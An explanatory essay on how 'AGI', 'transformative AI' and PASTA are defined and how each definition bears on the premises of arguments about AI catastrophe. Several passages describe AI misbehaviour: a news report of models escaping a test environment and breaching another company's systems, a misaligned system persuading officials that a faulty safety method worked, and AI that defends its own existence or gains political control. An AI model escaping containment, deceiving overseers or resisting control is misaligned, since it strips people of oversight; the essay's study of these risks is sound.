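# Defining advanced AI by its effects: transformative AI, prepotent AI and related terms in arguments about AI risk

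## Why do writers on AI risk look for a replacement for "AGI"?

A large literature on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Writers on this danger need a name for the systems that would pose it, and they usually use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ on which tasks and which people, so much that in 2026 informed people could disagree about whether the same system already qualified.

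Some writers have therefore tried to define advanced AI by its effects on the world. The best known term of this kind is "transformative AI", which means AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Other terms refer to AI that automates science and technology, or to AI that can do most remote work. "Prepotent" AI is AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, in a way that no group of people could stop or reverse. How useful each term is depends on the argument it appears in.

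### The argument in five premises

The case that misaligned AI could bring about a catastrophe comes in many versions. Most of them need five premises:

- Arrival: developers build AI systems of the relevant kind.
- Use: people deploy those systems widely enough, or in important enough places, to matter.
- Aims: some of the systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
- Control: people cannot stop them.
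- Harm: the result is a catastrophe.

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out a well-known version in six steps. It will become possible and affordable to build the systems (arrival), and there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them (use). It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway (aims). Some of this power-seeking will then grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity, which covers control and most of harm. Carlsmith makes each step conditional on earlier ones and gives each a rough probability. Carried over to the five premises, the structure is:

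P(catastrophe by this route) = P(arrival) × P(use | arrival) × P(aims | arrival, use) × P(control fails | arrival, use, aims) × P(harm | all of these)

The vertical bar means "given". Every factor after the first is conditional on arrival, so changing what counts as arrival changes all of them. For example, a number based on a survey's date for AGI, under an undemanding definition, should not be multiplied by a number based on an essay's judgement about controlling much more powerful AI, because the two assume different kinds of arrival.

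Arguments about AI risk usually introduce "AGI" as the name of what developers will build, then keep it as the subject of later premises. METR's *AGI*, a survey of definitions and possible impacts by a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains a typical example. It warns that AGI systems running major corporate, military or governmental functions would have power and resources that they could misuse for sabotage if they were misaligned. This warning depends on three separate suppositions: the systems exist, institutions have handed important functions to them, and their aims are wrong. A reader who already thinks of AGI as powerful and wilful may notice only one of them.

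Carlsmith states the premises of the argument in terms of "APS systems" (advanced, planning and strategically aware) rather than "AGI". Such systems outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that confer significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans using models of the world that represent reasonably accurately what follows from gaining power over people. A system can meet this definition without having general ability. The definition also doesn't specify what the systems will want. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own, treats the claim that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals as a separate premise.

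### Three ways to define AGI

Older definitions of AGI combined several ideas. One from 1997, quoted by METR, drew on brain science, psychology and economics. It required systems to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, to reason with general knowledge, and to be usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need human intelligence. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, most of the field narrowed the term as robotics lagged behind computing, first to tasks that a person could do at a computer and later to most of the economically valuable ones. More recent definitions tend to focus on brain science, psychology or economics alone.

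The psychological strand has its most exact statement in the work of Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*. They count a system as AGI if its cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". To make that measurable they turn to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognitive abilities that psychologists built up from over a century of statistical work on test results. They take ten broad abilities from it, give each a weight of 10%, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A score of 100% means AGI. They scored two OpenAI models:

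| Ability (maximum 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
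| Total | 27% | 57% |

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total score can mislead. A system could reach 90% while scoring zero on long-term memory storage, and the resulting kind of amnesia would severely limit it. They also allow that weightings other than their equal one could be reasonable. The most important caveat for arguments about risk is that they describe their subject as human-level AI, as opposed to "economy-level" AI, and deny that the score directly predicts automation or the spread of AI through the economy.

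They also list other kinds of strategically relevant AI that could come before or after AGI. One could engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen, another could run complex cyber campaigns against power grids or financial systems, and a third could keep itself going indefinitely, acquiring resources and defending its existence. Any of these might score well below 100%, so a policy that waited for AGI in this sense could wait too long.

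Some definitions of AGI also leave open whether a system must pursue goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims that AGI has arrived, points out that the psychometric approach excludes autonomous agency, and that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether performing well in response to prompts is enough. A machine that answers every test question but does nothing unprompted might therefore count as AGI.

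OpenAI, the company behind both of those models, put the economic strand into its charter, which defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition requires autonomy and measures work rather than a mental profile. But the work people pay for changes over time. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation and governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the definition contains a value judgement, because economic value depends on labour markets, wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward. If that is right, the threshold for AGI can move while the machine stays the same. For example, a task that software does at almost no cost may lose most of its market price, and other tasks would then make up the most valuable work.

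OpenAI has not kept to one definition either. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". As Johnson complained, this leaves open which humans the systems must be smarter than, and at what.

A third approach uses breadth and depth of ability, with no numerical threshold. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a Comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that current large language models qualify. Erika Johnson, describing the Comment for the University of California, explains that breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. Chen and colleagues do not require perfection or mastery of everything, since no individual person has either, nor do they require a human-like way of thinking.

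Chen and colleagues then weigh evidence in tiers, much as one might with a person. The lowest tier is adequate conversation, as in the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The next tier is expert performance, including gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in multiple domains. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few humans achieve. Chen and colleagues argue that the leading models meet the first two tiers and that this is enough.

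Philosophers objected quickly. In the discussion under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Tim Maudlin revived the old counterexample of a look-up table large enough to produce all the right answers without being intelligent. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the known mechanism by which language models generate text is enough to explain their behaviour, without inferring understanding. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticised a slip from "general intelligence" to "Artificial General Intelligence", as if the two were the same.

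For an argument about catastrophe, these objections matter less than a concession by Chen and colleagues that present models do not form independent goals or act unprompted. They reply that intelligence does not require autonomy, citing the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. Will Conner, another commenter, found this much too quick as an account of general intelligence. He may be right, but anyone who accepts the reply can no longer infer the premise about aims from the claim that a system is AGI, because an oracle of this sort would count as AGI without having goals of its own.

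These definitions classify machines of the same generation differently. GPT-5 scored 57% on one of them, and four months later Chen and colleagues classified the leading models as AGI. That makes it easy to build an argument that looks valid but is not: AGI is already here; AGI outperforms people at most valuable work; so machines already outperform people at most valuable work. The first premise is true only on a definition like that of Chen and colleagues, and the second only on OpenAI's. The change of definition is easy to spot in an argument this short, but harder in one that runs to forty pages.

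### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company's launch materials contain no formal claim to have reached AGI. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, a major OpenAI partner, then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

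Brockman drew attention to ARC-AGI-3, a set of game-like environments in which a system receives no instructions and must work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which makes the test, counts a system as AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around it, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with software that preserved its internal reasoning between requests. With the second setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize called this a major milestone but declined to claim that Astra was AGI, because the environments, unlike the world, are closed and rule-bound.

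Business Standard compared Astra with the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI reported that the model scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. These results show that Astra is more autonomous than its predecessors, but not whether it outperforms people at most valuable work, which nobody has measured.

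Sceptics used their own definitions of AGI or complained that none had been given. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had the full range of human abilities in mind when he told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Gary Marcus, a co-author of Hendrycks's definition, objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Marcus had a ten-point definition, of which Astra met one or two points. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", but also suggested it was "sort of" here.

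Very little of this dispute was about what Astra can do. The facts most relevant to risk were public, and they give the same reason to worry whether or not Astra counts as AGI. Axios reported that OpenAI had placed Astra at its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, that the company acknowledged the model was harder to monitor than it would like, and that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. By October, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, safety concerns had led OpenAI to abandon the planned release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

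### Defining a system by its effects

If general intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm, one remedy is to define advanced AI by its effects instead of its intelligence. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News in 2025 that he did not think it mattered whether the models were generally intelligent. Holden Karnofsky, an early user of "transformative AI", wanted a term broad enough to include systems that fall short of human ability in some respects. Helen Toner has since argued for replacing "AGI" with more specific milestones.

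A few definitions of AGI are already based on effects. METR mentions two, one requiring $100 billion in profits and the other 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit test because the iPhone has generated billions without being intelligent. This is correct as a point about intelligence, and it also implies that a definition based on effects must specify an effect large enough, and of the right kind, that a product like the iPhone could not cause it.

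Such definitions have their own ambiguity. For example, if a laboratory announces a vaccine "that ends" a disease, the phrase can mean at least three things.

- On the actual-effect reading, the vaccine has ended the disease. Nobody can apply the description until the last case is over.
- On the conditional-effect reading, the vaccine would end the disease under stated conditions, for instance if everyone took it. This can be true while every dose is still in a freezer.
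- On the capability reading, the vaccine can prevent the disease in a person who takes it, which a clinical trial can check.

METR's working definition of AGI is AI that "automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level". This leaves unclear whether the AI has already automated that work, would do so if firms adopted it, or is merely able to do the work. Similar distinctions apply to vaccines. A vaccine may protect each patient yet be unable to end a disease that also lives in wild animals. Or it may be able to end the disease if everyone takes it, but fail because half the population refuses.

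The choice of definition determines which premise includes the uncertainty about adoption. Suppose, for illustration, that there is an 80% chance that developers build AI able to do most office work, and a 50% chance that firms adopt it widely once it exists. If the definition requires only the capability, the premise that the AI arrives has a probability of 0.8 and the premise that it is used has a probability of 0.5. If the definition requires the actual effect, the AI has not arrived until firms have adopted it widely, so arrival has a probability of 0.4 and use has a probability of 1. The product is 0.4 in both cases, so the second definition makes the premise about use true by definition without making catastrophe more likely. A reader who is thinking only about laboratories may overlook the doubt about adoption, because it is now part of the first premise.

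A definition can be judged by which of the five premises it makes true by definition, which it makes easier to support, and which it leaves untouched. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition sets a measurable threshold for arrival and does not affect the other four premises. The definition in OpenAI's charter also supports the premise about use, because firms have an obvious motive to deploy systems that outperform their staff. It lends a little support to the premise about aims, since a highly autonomous system has more room to go wrong than one that only answers questions, but an autonomous system may still pursue exactly what its owners want. Carlsmith's APS systems plan and understand power by definition, which makes it easier to argue that they would be hard to control but makes the first premise more demanding. Impact-based definitions do not establish the premise about harm, even though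 they begin with consequences, because a transition as large as the industrial revolution could be a good one.

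## What makes AI "transformative"?

"Transformative AI" (TAI) began as a funder's term for comparing causes. Karnofsky (2016) defined it in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving), a grant-making organisation that was about to make risks from advanced AI a major priority. He began with the largest effect that developments in a field could conceivably have, even if the extreme outcomes were unlikely. In US policy, the biggest changes he and his colleagues had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For AI, he thought the right comparison was with the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which in his view had permanently changed the nature of civilisation. The post leaves the dangers of AI for later discussion, so the definition measures importance and implies nothing about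 risk.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

On the rough definition, TAI is AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution. Karnofsky thought this left a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

- Unaided science: AI systems are capable of doing everything that human scientists do in developing some other technology, without human help, and people eventually credit that technology with being the main driver of such a transition.
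- Paid work: AI systems are capable of performing, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs worldwide or over half of total world wages.
- AI-centred technology: surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology that itself consists largely of AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition.

The word "unaided" in the first route separates these systems from the research tools of 2016. Karnofsky did not predict that people would stop doing research, and he thought that scientists and AI together might make faster progress than AI alone. He later developed this route into a separate concept, PASTA, for AI that automates science and technology. The second route uses a list of tasks fixed at 2016, so changes in prices and wages cannot move its threshold, though they might move the one in OpenAI's charter.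 But the list will go out of date, and an AI system that could do all the jobs of 2016 would change the economy less if many of those jobs had already disappeared.

Karnofsky expected that nearly anything meeting the usual definitions of AGI or superintelligence would also qualify as transformative by the paid-work route, but AI could be transformative with much narrower abilities. For example, a system that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it were useless for most other jobs. He included such systems because their benefits and risks might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention. He also included them because his forecast of at least a 10% chance of TAI within 20 years relied on there being many paths to it, some of which did not require copying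 most of what human brains do.

He also remarked that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. If AI systems could do most of the paid tasks of 2016 at the cost of human labor, but governments banned them from nearly all workplaces, they would meet the detailed definition, because its paid-work route concerns only capability. They wouldn't meet the rough definition, because no transition would have happened. Conversely, AI that never works unaided could meet the rough definition by making human biologists so productive that they radically change medicine and farming. It would still fail every part of the detailed definition, because people would do some of the science, AI couldn't do most paid work, and the technology driving the change would be biological.

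The two definitions differ in how far they depend on AI's actual effects rather than its capabilities. AI meets the rough definition only once a transition is at least under way. The paid-work route depends on capability, and in principle one could test it by giving the systems the work. The unaided-science route depends on both, because the AI need only be capable of the research, but the resulting technology must eventually get the credit for a transition, which nobody can check until long afterwards. The route through surveillance or weapons comes closest to requiring actual effects, although "sufficiently advanced" could also refer to capability alone.

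The actual-effect reading has an odd consequence, which *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* illustrates with two imaginary systems. The AI of 2025 could cause a transition, but the AI of 2026 is the one that does. If only the later system is TAI, a system's status depends on what else happens in the world as well as on its own properties. If the earlier system counts too, the term may not pick out the event that people care about. Some forecasters already believe that existing AI would eventually be transformative and that future AI will just get there faster. On some definitions, they believe that TAI is already here.

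### How large is the change?

Open Philanthropy found that most people who read the rough definition misunderstood it. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser attributes this partly to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something much smaller. To show the intended size, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around any other event on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars and the so-called second and third industrial revolutions. The chart omits the agricultural revolution because it mostly predates recorded history.

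This is a very high bar. An AI system that mattered as much as electricity or computers, which people usually associate with the second and third industrial revolutions, would not meet it. Muehlhauser allows that the impact might be more or less "locked in" before it is felt, so it can come later, but it must be just as large.

Even so, a chart of six measures cannot settle every case. It compares events by how much they changed several long-run trends at once, and a future change might affect some of those trends but not others. For instance, a surveillance state of unprecedented reach could transform political life with little effect on income or life expectancy. Karnofsky acknowledged this difficulty, writing that whether a leap in surveillance would count as transformative depended on how it played out.

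### Lower levels of transformation

Other writers wanted to apply the term to smaller changes. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) found four definitions of TAI in use and considered all of them ambiguous. Allan Dafoe's referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" but didn't specify how much change is radical. Michael Horowitz's covered everything between AI that performs a narrow task and superintelligence.

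To sort out the meanings, they turned to the history of technology and found that every change people call transformative was practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources it had. Electricity qualifies because societies have come to depend on it, and trying to remove it now would disrupt health care and trade and very likely kill a great many people. Nuclear weapons qualify because they permanently altered the calculations that great powers make about war.

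Irreversibility cannot be enough by itself, as one of their own examples suggests. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is now almost impossible to displace, even though many people think its arrangement of keys is a poor one. Few would call it a transformation of society. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone therefore add two dimensions. Breadth is the number of areas of life that a change affects, and extremity is how large the change is for its time. The result is three levels:

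| Level | Practically irreversible change in | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative AI | mainly one domain, such as warfare or education | nuclear weapons |
| Transformative AI | most important aspects of life and society | electricity, the internal combustion engine |
| Radically transformative AI | the measures of human progress and well-being themselves, or trends that once seemed irreversible | the agricultural and industrial revolutions |

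Karnofsky's transformative AI matches the bottom row, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call radically transformative AI. Their "transformative AI" is a much weaker claim, which they hoped more scholars would accept. Their distinction has not removed the ambiguity. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report for policy-makers, still lists meanings that range from the reorganisation of particular industries, some of it already happening, to Karnofsky's. A speaker who says that AI will be transformative may therefore get agreement from people who expect only a change comparable to the one electricity brought.

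How much warning people would get also depends partly on whether AI passes through the lower levels first. Steam power changed particular industries before driving a much larger transition, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare without leading directly to broader change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave open which pattern AI will follow, but they point out that preparing for radically transformative AI would be a very different task if it could arrive without the lower levels coming first.

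All three definitions refer to AI with the "potential" to lead to such change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone chose this word because nobody can be certain in advance what level of change a given type of system will cause. With this wording, people can apply the terms before the change happens, which they could not do on the actual-effect reading. The disadvantage is that this conditional-effect reading does not specify the conditions, and almost any powerful technology has the potential for something under some conditions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their own day, with no further technical advance, could already be narrowly transformative if states used it widely for surveillance or put it into swarms of armed drones. They thought that whether surveillance did have this effect would depend more on politics than on technology.

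### A tenfold acceleration

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on when TAI might arrive, defined it more specifically as software that "causes a tenfold acceleration in the rate of growth of the world economy", assuming people use it wherever that would be profitable (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2020, *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*).

If the world economy would otherwise grow by 2% or 3% a year, this means growth of 20% or 30%. An economy growing at a yearly rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a rate of 2%, *g* is 0.02 and the answer is about 35 years. The difference that a tenfold acceleration makes is easier to see over a whole working life:

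| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 35 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35.0 | 2 |
| 3% | 23.4 | 2.8 |
| 20% | 3.8 | about 590 |
| 30% | 2.6 | about 9,700 |

The definition doesn't require the faster growth to last 35 years, and it might well run into limits long before then. A decade of 20% growth would still make the economy about six times as large, compared with about 1.2 times as large at 2%.

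The assumption that a system is used wherever it would be profitable gives the definition a conditional-effect reading. A system that never leaves the laboratory can qualify if such use would produce the growth. Slow purchasing departments and cautious managers therefore don't affect whether TAI exists, but the system's cost does. A system that could do any job, but only at a thousand times the current worker's wage, would be profitable in very few places and so might not speed up growth at all.

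The definition is more exact than Karnofsky's in one respect, because it gives a number. But the number refers to economic growth if firms adopted the software wherever it would be profitable, which may never happen. Until it does, economists would have to estimate what growth would be under those conditions, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on every fact about the software.

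### Do computers already qualify?

Karnofsky continued to use the term but defined it even more loosely. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?* (2021), he describes TAI as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". One reader criticized this definition and the more elaborate ones in a long comment.

The critic's best argument compares economic growth during the industrial revolution with growth since 1940. By some definitions, the industrial revolution lasted from 1760 to 1840, and the world economy almost tripled in that time. In the 80 years from 1940 to 2020, it grew about thirtyfold. Those years also included the fall of one superpower, the rise of another, and the founding of the United Nations and the European Union. If the industrial revolution is the standard, the computer age seems to have met it already. Growth on this scale could not have happened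 without software, so perhaps existing software has already "precipitated" a transition.

But the critic also notes that the economy more than tripled between 1940 and 1965, when computers were still rare, so much of the growth must have had other causes. The industrial revolution also stands out more for what happened to growth afterwards than for how much the economy grew in 80 years. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone report that historians commonly treat it as the start of self-sustaining growth, a change in how the whole system behaved. Computers arrived when that kind of growth was already well established. The critic's figures work out to growth of about 1.4% a year in the first period and 4.3% in the second, which is about a threefold acceleration, while Cotra's definition requires a tenfold one.

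This reply defends Cotra's version against the example, but not the rough version. The phrase "comparable to the industrial revolution" doesn't specify whether the comparison concerns total growth, the change in the growth rate, or politics and daily life, so two people could agree on the entire economic history of the next century and still disagree about whether it contained TAI.

The critic also had two objections to the growth version. First, if growth rose tenfold while software's share of the economy stayed as it is now, and better software was one essential cause among several, it would be unclear whether software had caused the acceleration. The second objection, which seems more damaging, is that dangerous change could come with slow growth. The critic imagines a world economy that grows at only 1% a year for 150 years, ending about four and a half times larger. Over that time, AI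 could still gradually shift a society's values, or fix them so firmly that later generations could not change them. A definition based on growth would exclude such outcomes, even though they are the kind that people concerned about AI worry about.

Karnofsky agreed that TAI was vague, and that he couldn't just give the term to superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. But he thought it pointed to something important and had not seen a better way to do so. He noted that a footnote in Cotra's report allows that AI could be transformative without affecting growth in the way described. The critic doubted that most readers could tell what the term referred to, or that "transformative AI" was much clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI".

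Both have a point, since they need the term for different purposes. A funder deciding whether to take AI seriously can manage with a vague description of something enormous, but someone who wants to estimate the probability that TAI will arrive, and multiply it by other probabilities, needs to know what would count as TAI. The footnote makes Cotra's definition less exact than it looked, because fast growth becomes a typical sign of TAI rather than a requirement.

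### Kokotajlo and the point of no return

Kokotajlo objects to growth as a measure for a different reason. He thinks people who forecast AI should care most about the "point of no return", when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could be the day someone deploys an advanced misaligned system, the day its training finishes, or years earlier if weaker systems have already set events on a bad course. He expects humanity's influence to decline over an extended period rather than disappear on a single day.

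He starts by observing that faster economic growth and the point of no return would both result from progress in AI. One set of abilities would speed up the economy after some delay, and another set, perhaps overlapping, would bring about the point of no return after a delay of its own. Nobody has shown that the two sets are closely related or that the delays are similar, so he puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two events to happen at about the same time.

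He then gives reasons why the point of no return might come first. The skills needed for politics or war could be easier to build than those needed to speed up a whole economy. AI has to be cheaper than workers to replace them, but a political faction might be willing to spend a million dollars a day to run a single very capable adviser, which could end up effectively controlling the faction. Factories and chip plants take years to build, while a political takeover might take much less time. A misaligned system might not even need to take over. If it could convince the relevant officials that a defective safety method had worked, and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid, delay would work in its favor.

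Some of the scenarios don't involve AI with aims of its own. A company or government that dismissed the risks could use its latest systems to win the public argument. Persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that safety problems became much harder to solve. Rival superpowers might keep their best AI secret, so that growth did not accelerate even though it could have.

Not all of these scenarios count against Cotra's definition, because she assumes profitable use everywhere and does not rely on measured growth. If a superpower hoards AI that would speed up the economy tenfold, the AI still meets her definition. So does AI whose economic effects are delayed while factories are built. Kokotajlo's example of an expensive system is a much better counterexample. It costs $10,000 for each hour of thought and is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting what people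 will do. It would be profitable in too few places to transform the economy until its cost fell or its abilities improved, yet it neutralises its opponents and passes the point of no return. A system with narrow political or military skills could do the same. Cotra's definition would exclude both systems, which are among those a safety researcher would most want to notice.

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. He thinks it was fairly clear by then whose power and culture would prevail, and that others could do little to change it. But the industrial revolution is usually dated from 1760, and on his reading of the data, world growth did not really pick up until around 1850, after most of the conquest had taken place.

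A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the post disputed how little growth had sped up before 1700. World population had grown by about 0.18% a year in the period up to then, twice the rate of the period before, and it grew by 0.41% a year between 1700 and 1820. Kokotajlo accepted that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth would presumably speed up there first, but he maintained that most of his arguments apply to that measure too. This seems right for the arguments about cost and politics, which don't depend on where one measures growth, but the example of the empires is weaker if growth in the conquering countries was already speeding up. Kokotajlo had warned against relying heavily on that analogy, and he allowed that the point of no return might come at the same time as faster growth, or years after it.

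The rough definition would eventually cover all these cases, because permanent loss of human control over the future is surely a transition as significant as the industrial revolution. But on the actual-effect reading, the system would not count as TAI until the transition was under way, and by then the point of no return could already have passed.

### The premises that TAI supplies

The concept of TAI supports the premise about use more than it supports the other premises in the five-premise argument. The actual-effect reading makes this premise true by definition. The paid-work route and Cotra's version don't guarantee that the system will be used, but both include a condition about cost or profit, so firms would have an obvious motive to adopt it. The premise about arrival is more probable because many different kinds of AI would count as TAI, but less probable because the required change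 is so large.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's test of irreversibility does not supply the premise about control, because a change can be impossible to reverse while people remain in charge of every machine involved in it. Nobody can undo the electrification of the world, for example, but engineers switch power stations off every day.

The definition also leaves the premise about harm open, as other impact-based definitions do. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone show how much the industrial revolution mattered with two curves, one for average income and one for the capacity to make war.

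No version of the definition supports the premise about aims, and the breadth of the term can even weaken it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 30% chance that the first TAI will be a general system that acts on its own, a 30% chance that it will be a set of specialised tools, and a 40% chance that TAI never arrives. Suppose also that general systems would have a 40% chance of pursuing goals nobody intended, and the tools a 2% chance. The probability that TAI arrives with unintended aims is then 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.02, or 12.6%. Multiplying the 60% chance of TAI by the 40% that applies only to general systems would wrongly give 24%, nearly twice as much.

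## What follows if AI can automate science and technology?

Karnofsky dealt with the vagueness of "transformative AI" partly by focusing on one kind of AI that he thought could cause the transition. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) calls it PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA builds on the part of his 2016 definition about AI that does science unaided. It drops the condition that people must eventually credit the resulting technology with a transition, so whether PASTA exists depends only on what the systems can do.

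Karnofsky wanted to discuss the future of AI without the "unnecessary baggage" of AGI. Like the research systems in his earlier definition, PASTA could be useless for most other jobs, but he thinks it would still be enough to make this century the most important in history.

PASTA could be a single system or a collection, and a collection seems more likely given how Karnofsky expects developers to build it. He begins with a deliberately unrealistic method, in which one AI learns by trial and error to play a game called "Cause scientific and technological advancement". Its moves include downloading papers and designing experiments, and human judges rate how much its work speeds up science and technology. In practice, he expects developers to train different AIs for different roles, such as writing papers or criticising blueprints, because people who already do this work can supply many good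 examples. Other AIs could manage these, or judge whether a paper is original and free of errors. Companies might build many such systems for commercial reasons, without planning to automate science, until some set of them could do all the research work that used to require a person.

If PASTA develops this way, it will have no launch date and no single developer. A regulator who tested each product separately might never find one that met the definition.

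### The feedback loop

Karnofsky expects so much from PASTA because of a feedback loop. Computers already contribute to innovation but can't do every part of it, so its pace depends on the number of human researchers, which is limited by slow population growth. PASTA would remove this limit. Some of its ideas would be better or cheaper ways to make PASTA systems, so more of them could run and produce more ideas. The systems could also copy themselves, even for a single task, and run at different speeds. They might modify themselves to become better researchers, but the loop doesn't require this. Karnofsky thinks PASTA could cause explosive progress even if it were only as good as people at making more PASTA systems.

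Whether such a loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists often study this with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Its central equation is:

growth of A = δ · L^λ · A^(φ−1)

- A is the level of technology, and "growth of A" is its proportional growth, such as 0.05 (5%) a year. For AI software, A can stand for algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to reach a given level of ability.
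- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ (delta) is a constant that converts the other quantities into a rate of growth.
- λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers add. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is less than 1, they partly duplicate one another's work.
- φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, past discoveries make the next ones easier. If it is negative, they make the next ones harder, for example because researchers have already found the easy ones. The exponent is φ − 1 because the same advance is a smaller percentage of a larger total.

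If L stays the same and φ is less than 1, growth slows as A rises. Cunningham and colleagues report that φ is well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, so steady progress in these industries requires ever more research.

PASTA changes what happens to L. Suppose that research labour grows in proportion to technology, so that L = c · A for some constant c. Putting this into the equation gives:

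growth of A = δ · c^λ · A^(λ+φ−1)

Growth now rises with A only if λ + φ is greater than 1. If the sum is 1, growth stays constant. If it is less than 1, growth slows, even though the number of AI researchers keeps increasing.

For example, suppose λ is 0.75 and technology (A) starts at a level of 1, initially growing at 5% a year. If φ is 0.5, λ + φ is 1.25 and the growth rate is proportional to A^0.25. If φ is 0, λ + φ is 0.75 and the growth rate is proportional to A^−0.25.

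| Level of technology | Growth per year if φ = 0.5 | Years to reach this level | Growth per year if φ = 0 | Years to reach this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 16 | 10% | 40 | 2.5% | 80 |
| 256 | 20% | 60 | 1.25% | 240 |

With φ at 0.5, the equation makes technology infinite after 80 years. No real process could do that, so some assumption would have to fail first. With φ at 0, growth gradually slows even if research is fully automated, but much more slowly than with a fixed number of researchers. With a fixed number, the growth rate would already have fallen to about 0.3% by the time technology reached a level of 16.

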